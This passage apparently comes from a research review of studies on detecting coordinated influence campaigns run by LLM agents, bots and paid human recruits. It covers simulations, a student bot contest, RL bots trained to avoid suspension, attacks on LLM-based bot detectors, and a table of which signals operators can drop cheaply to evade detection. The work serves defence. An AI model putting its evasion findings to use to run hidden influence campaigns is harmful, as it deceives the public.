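The main reason is that the simulated channels were so alike. With no campaign present, the median channel scored 0.14 in the real data and 6.1 in the simulation, about 40 times higher. One model wrote for all the channels in response to the same headlines, so they produced near-identical posts all day. The detector looks for a small group of unusually similar channels, but in the simulation all the channels were similar. A lesser reason is that the campaign channels also published much more ordinary material in this test, which diluted the campaign posts.

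This result only partly forecasts what will happen on real platforms as more people write with chatbots. Real users have their own opinions and use several models, so they are unlikely to become as uniform as 100 copies of one model. But the amount of AI text on LinkedIn suggests that some platforms are moving in that direction, and the meaning detector depends on ordinary people differing from one another. The result is stronger as a warning about research methods, because a detector tested entirely inside a simulation can look useless when the simulated crowd is too uniform.

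### Persuaded channels

In some runs, the researchers let ordinary simulated channels see the campaign's posts. These channels rarely forwarded the posts but did repeat the claims in their own words. In each of the two runs with the reworded campaign, 15 ordinary channels repeated the claims, in 46 posts in one run and 31 in the other. When no ordinary channel could see the campaign, none repeated its claims.

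The detector then mistook many of the persuaded channels for members. In each of the two runs it flagged 11 of the 15, or 73%, compared with about half of the other ordinary channels. The difference is real but modest, and it is based on very few channels. It makes sense, because a channel that has adopted a claim publishes posts that mean the same as the campaign's, and a detector that compares meaning cannot tell who started the claim from who came to believe it.

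This error would do the most harm in a search for recruits, because a successful campaign creates more persuaded people. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at account history, changes in network position and the direction of influence. Those would help if a platform could see that one group always raised a claim first. The simulated channels may also be more easily influenced than real ones, since language models readily adopt whatever is in their input.

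### Agents that share only a goal

An operator could try to avoid leaving traces by giving each poster only a goal and no contact with the others. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of something close to this, with 50 AI agents on an imitation of X. Ten had orders to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

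The researchers ran the campaign with three levels of organisation. In the first, the ten agents knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met regularly to vote on strategy.

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | About 0.62 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
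| Re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | Not applicable |

Even the agents that knew only the goal behaved like a team. They directed 82% of their re-shares to one another, compared with about 18% if they had chosen at random. Voting on strategy added little beyond knowing the teammates' names.

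The result suggests, but doesn't prove, that a shared goal is hard to hide. Nobody told the agents to hide anything, and the study tested no detector. One model wrote for all 50 agents, so some of the similarity among the ten campaign agents may come from giving the same model the same instructions. The comparison is also a little unfair because the ordinary agents held opposing views. Volunteers who already supported the candidate would be a better comparison, since they share the campaign's goal. Orlando and colleagues ran each version only three times and acknowledge that 50 agents is a small number.

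### Students rewarded for volume

*On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes Capture the Narrative, a four-week competition in which 108 student teams from 18 Australian universities built AI bots to sway an election in an invented country. The students made the strategic choices themselves. The bots' audience was 4,000 simulated citizens who read posts, changed their minds and voted.

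The bots wrote 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the platform. With at most 40 bots per team, that is at least 58 posts per bot per day. Some students had planned subtle campaigns but gave them up when they saw that the scoring rewarded engagement. Seven of the 44 strategy descriptions collected afterwards mention deliberately switching to spam, and Vassar and colleagues judge that most teams put volume first.

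The students adapted to the rewards. They had no detector to adapt to, and posting heavily carried no risk. On a platform that removes accounts for heavy posting, the same students might have posted less. Still, the result suggests why a real operator might keep posting heavily even when that is dangerous. Moldova's curators paid for each approved link and were pressing for more followers, and Meta, X and TikTok also show people what gets attention.

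The students' median confidence in spotting bots was the same before and after they built them, although only 83 answered the second survey, compared with 256 for the first. Afterward, they felt clearly less guilt and shame about spreading misinformation and worried less about the consequences, but their stated ethical positions hardly changed. Recruits might go through something similar, but a game with no victims is weak evidence for that.

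### Real people as an audience

Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BotSim*, used real users' records without involving the users. They took a year of posts and comments by 1,907 people in six Reddit news communities and added 1,000 AI-driven accounts that replied to them. A text-only detector was right 51% of the time, compared with 66% for simply labelling every account human. The best detector, which also used the links between accounts, reached 90%.

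The network detectors had an advantage they wouldn't have on a live site. The human comments were written before the experiment, so no human could reply to a bot, and an account that writes to people but never gets a reply is easy to pick out. When Qiao and colleagues reversed some of the links to imitate human replies, accuracy fell at first, then recovered once they had reversed more than half. A recruit's friends reply from the first day, so detectors wouldn't have this clue.

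Another experiment did put people and bots on the same platform. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed five days of activity on a private site with accounts for 225 paid participants, only 86 of whom were active, and 80 bots. The bots had learned in advance, by trial and error, to spread a message without getting suspended. Each of the four campaigns started with five active bots and kept 15 in reserve to replace any that the site suspended.

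Participants could report accounts they thought were bots. They reported 77 accounts, of which 42 were bots, and missed the other 38 bots. Weighting each report by the reporter's reliability gave a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.51. Participants got no feedback and didn't improve over the five days. Three kinds of ready-made detector did little better than chance, with accuracies between 39% and 56%. Retraining them on data from the experiment helped a lot, and combining them with human reports worked best.

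Accounts reported several times were much more likely to be bots than accounts reported once. About 26% of all accounts were bots, compared with 47% of those reported once and six of the seven reported four times. Four reports therefore multiplied the odds that an account was a bot by about 17. On the platform where one account in 2,000 belongs to a recruit, the same increase would still leave a less than 1% chance that an account reported four times belonged to a recruit.

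The participants were also judging whether accounts were bots, which doesn't help identify recruits because the correct answer for every recruit is "no." No published experiment here had people post for a hidden operator while other people or programs tried to find them. An operator with bots can also keep 15 reserve accounts at almost no cost, but under a rule of one account per person, each reserve account requires recruiting another person.

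Orenstein (2026) reports in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* that attacks on bot detectors built on language models cut their accuracy by up to 48%, while a defence combining several models kept accuracy at 86%.

### What channels and agents can stand in for

Some of these results should apply to recruits almost unchanged. A detector that looks for identical text fails on reworded posts whether a bot, a channel or a recruit publishes them. Detectors that look for shared links or matching posting times likewise fail when operators vary them.

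The successes transfer less well to real people's accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested channels with two weeks of history, and they point out that real operations often use older accounts and human operators. A recruit's account may hold years of family news, which makes the campaign's posts harder to spot but also gives a platform earlier posts to compare them with. Recruits also differ from one another more than copies of one model do, so a detector that groups ten invented channels by the shared meaning of their posts may have more trouble grouping ten recruits.

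In other ways, people are easier to catch than agents, because they cut corners and a reporter can infiltrate their operation, as happened in Moldova. The simulations described here don't include this kind of infiltration.

Larger simulations don't solve this. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and compared each with a matching run that had no campaign. They caution that the results don't estimate real-world persuasion. They also write that real people can deliver centrally shaped AI text, and that detectors should look at the collective behaviour of accounts over time.

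That arrangement already exists as a product. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call it "cyborg propaganda" and describe several companies whose tools coordinate supporters. One platform, LogiVote, generates a different AI-written comment for each user to post from their own account. Investigative reporting confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. This is closer to the case of interest than any of the experiments, although users of such an app know they are taking part in a campaign. Their audience doesn't know that somebody is directing them.

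Kunst and colleagues expect such tools to imitate each user's voice well enough to hide the coordination, but their paper is conceptual and this is an inference. That expectation may be too pessimistic, at least for accounts with enough older posts, because the authorship programs Zeng and Nini tested mostly rejected a chatbot's imitations of particular people.

### What it costs an operator to lose each signal

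Detectors most easily lose the signals that operators can give up without losing anything they want. Rewording is the clearest case, since a language model reworded the posts for every channel in the Telegram test. Operators who want a slow change of mood can spread out their posts with little loss. Those who want a trending hashtag lose much more by doing so, because they need many posts quickly. India's party volunteers needed thousands of tweets within half an hour. Operators can also drop a link without loss unless they want people to visit the site.

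Volume is different, because going quiet removed three quarters of the campaign posts in that test. An operator can make up the number with four times as many accounts, which is easy with bots. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), the Riga study that bought fake engagement, found fake accounts for sale at between 1 and 72 euro cents each, with the highest price on the Russian network VKontakte. Five weeks later, platforms had removed about half of the accounts behind the purchased engagement, but replacing them at those prices would cost little.

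The calculation is very different for recruits, since by a curator's count Moldova's organisers phoned about 100 people for each one they kept. With a personhood credential, the operator has to find four times as many people to run a quiet campaign, though the campaign is no easier to detect.

| Signal | What the operator gives up by hiding it | Loss to detectors | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
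| Identical wording | Almost nothing | Measured on Telegram data | Inferred, but hardly in doubt |
| Posting together | Little, unless the aim is to trend | Measured on Telegram data | Inferred |
| Shared links | Visits to a website | Measured on Telegram data | Inferred |
| Volume | Three quarters of the campaign posts, or four times as many accounts | Measured on Telegram data | Post count measured, effect on opinion unknown |
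| Knowing and boosting teammates | About a quarter of outside re-shares | Not tested with a detector | Measured, but only among simulated agents |
| A shared goal | The campaign itself | Not tested with a detector | Inferred |
| Payment | Most paid recruits, probably | Not tested | Inferred from Moldova |
| Recruitment | The real accounts | Not tested | Inferred from a curator's figures |

The top of the ranking is therefore much better supported than the bottom. Experiments have shown what happens to detectors when wording and timing vary, but nobody has measured how much an operator loses by paying recruits less openly or recruiting them more cautiously. The order also depends on the operator, because payment is essential to a network like Moldova's but irrelevant to one whose participants act out of conviction.

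Investigators may struggle to trace payments even when operators can't easily disguise them. The Riga researchers paid their suppliers in cryptocurrency and could reliably trace only four of ten payments from end to end, because the suppliers' payment services mix many customers' money together. One supplier in Russia took in an estimated $265,261 over two years. The researchers recommend that platforms work more closely with financial intelligence units, the government offices that receive reports of suspicious transactions. Such an office might also notice one sender paying 200 people every month.
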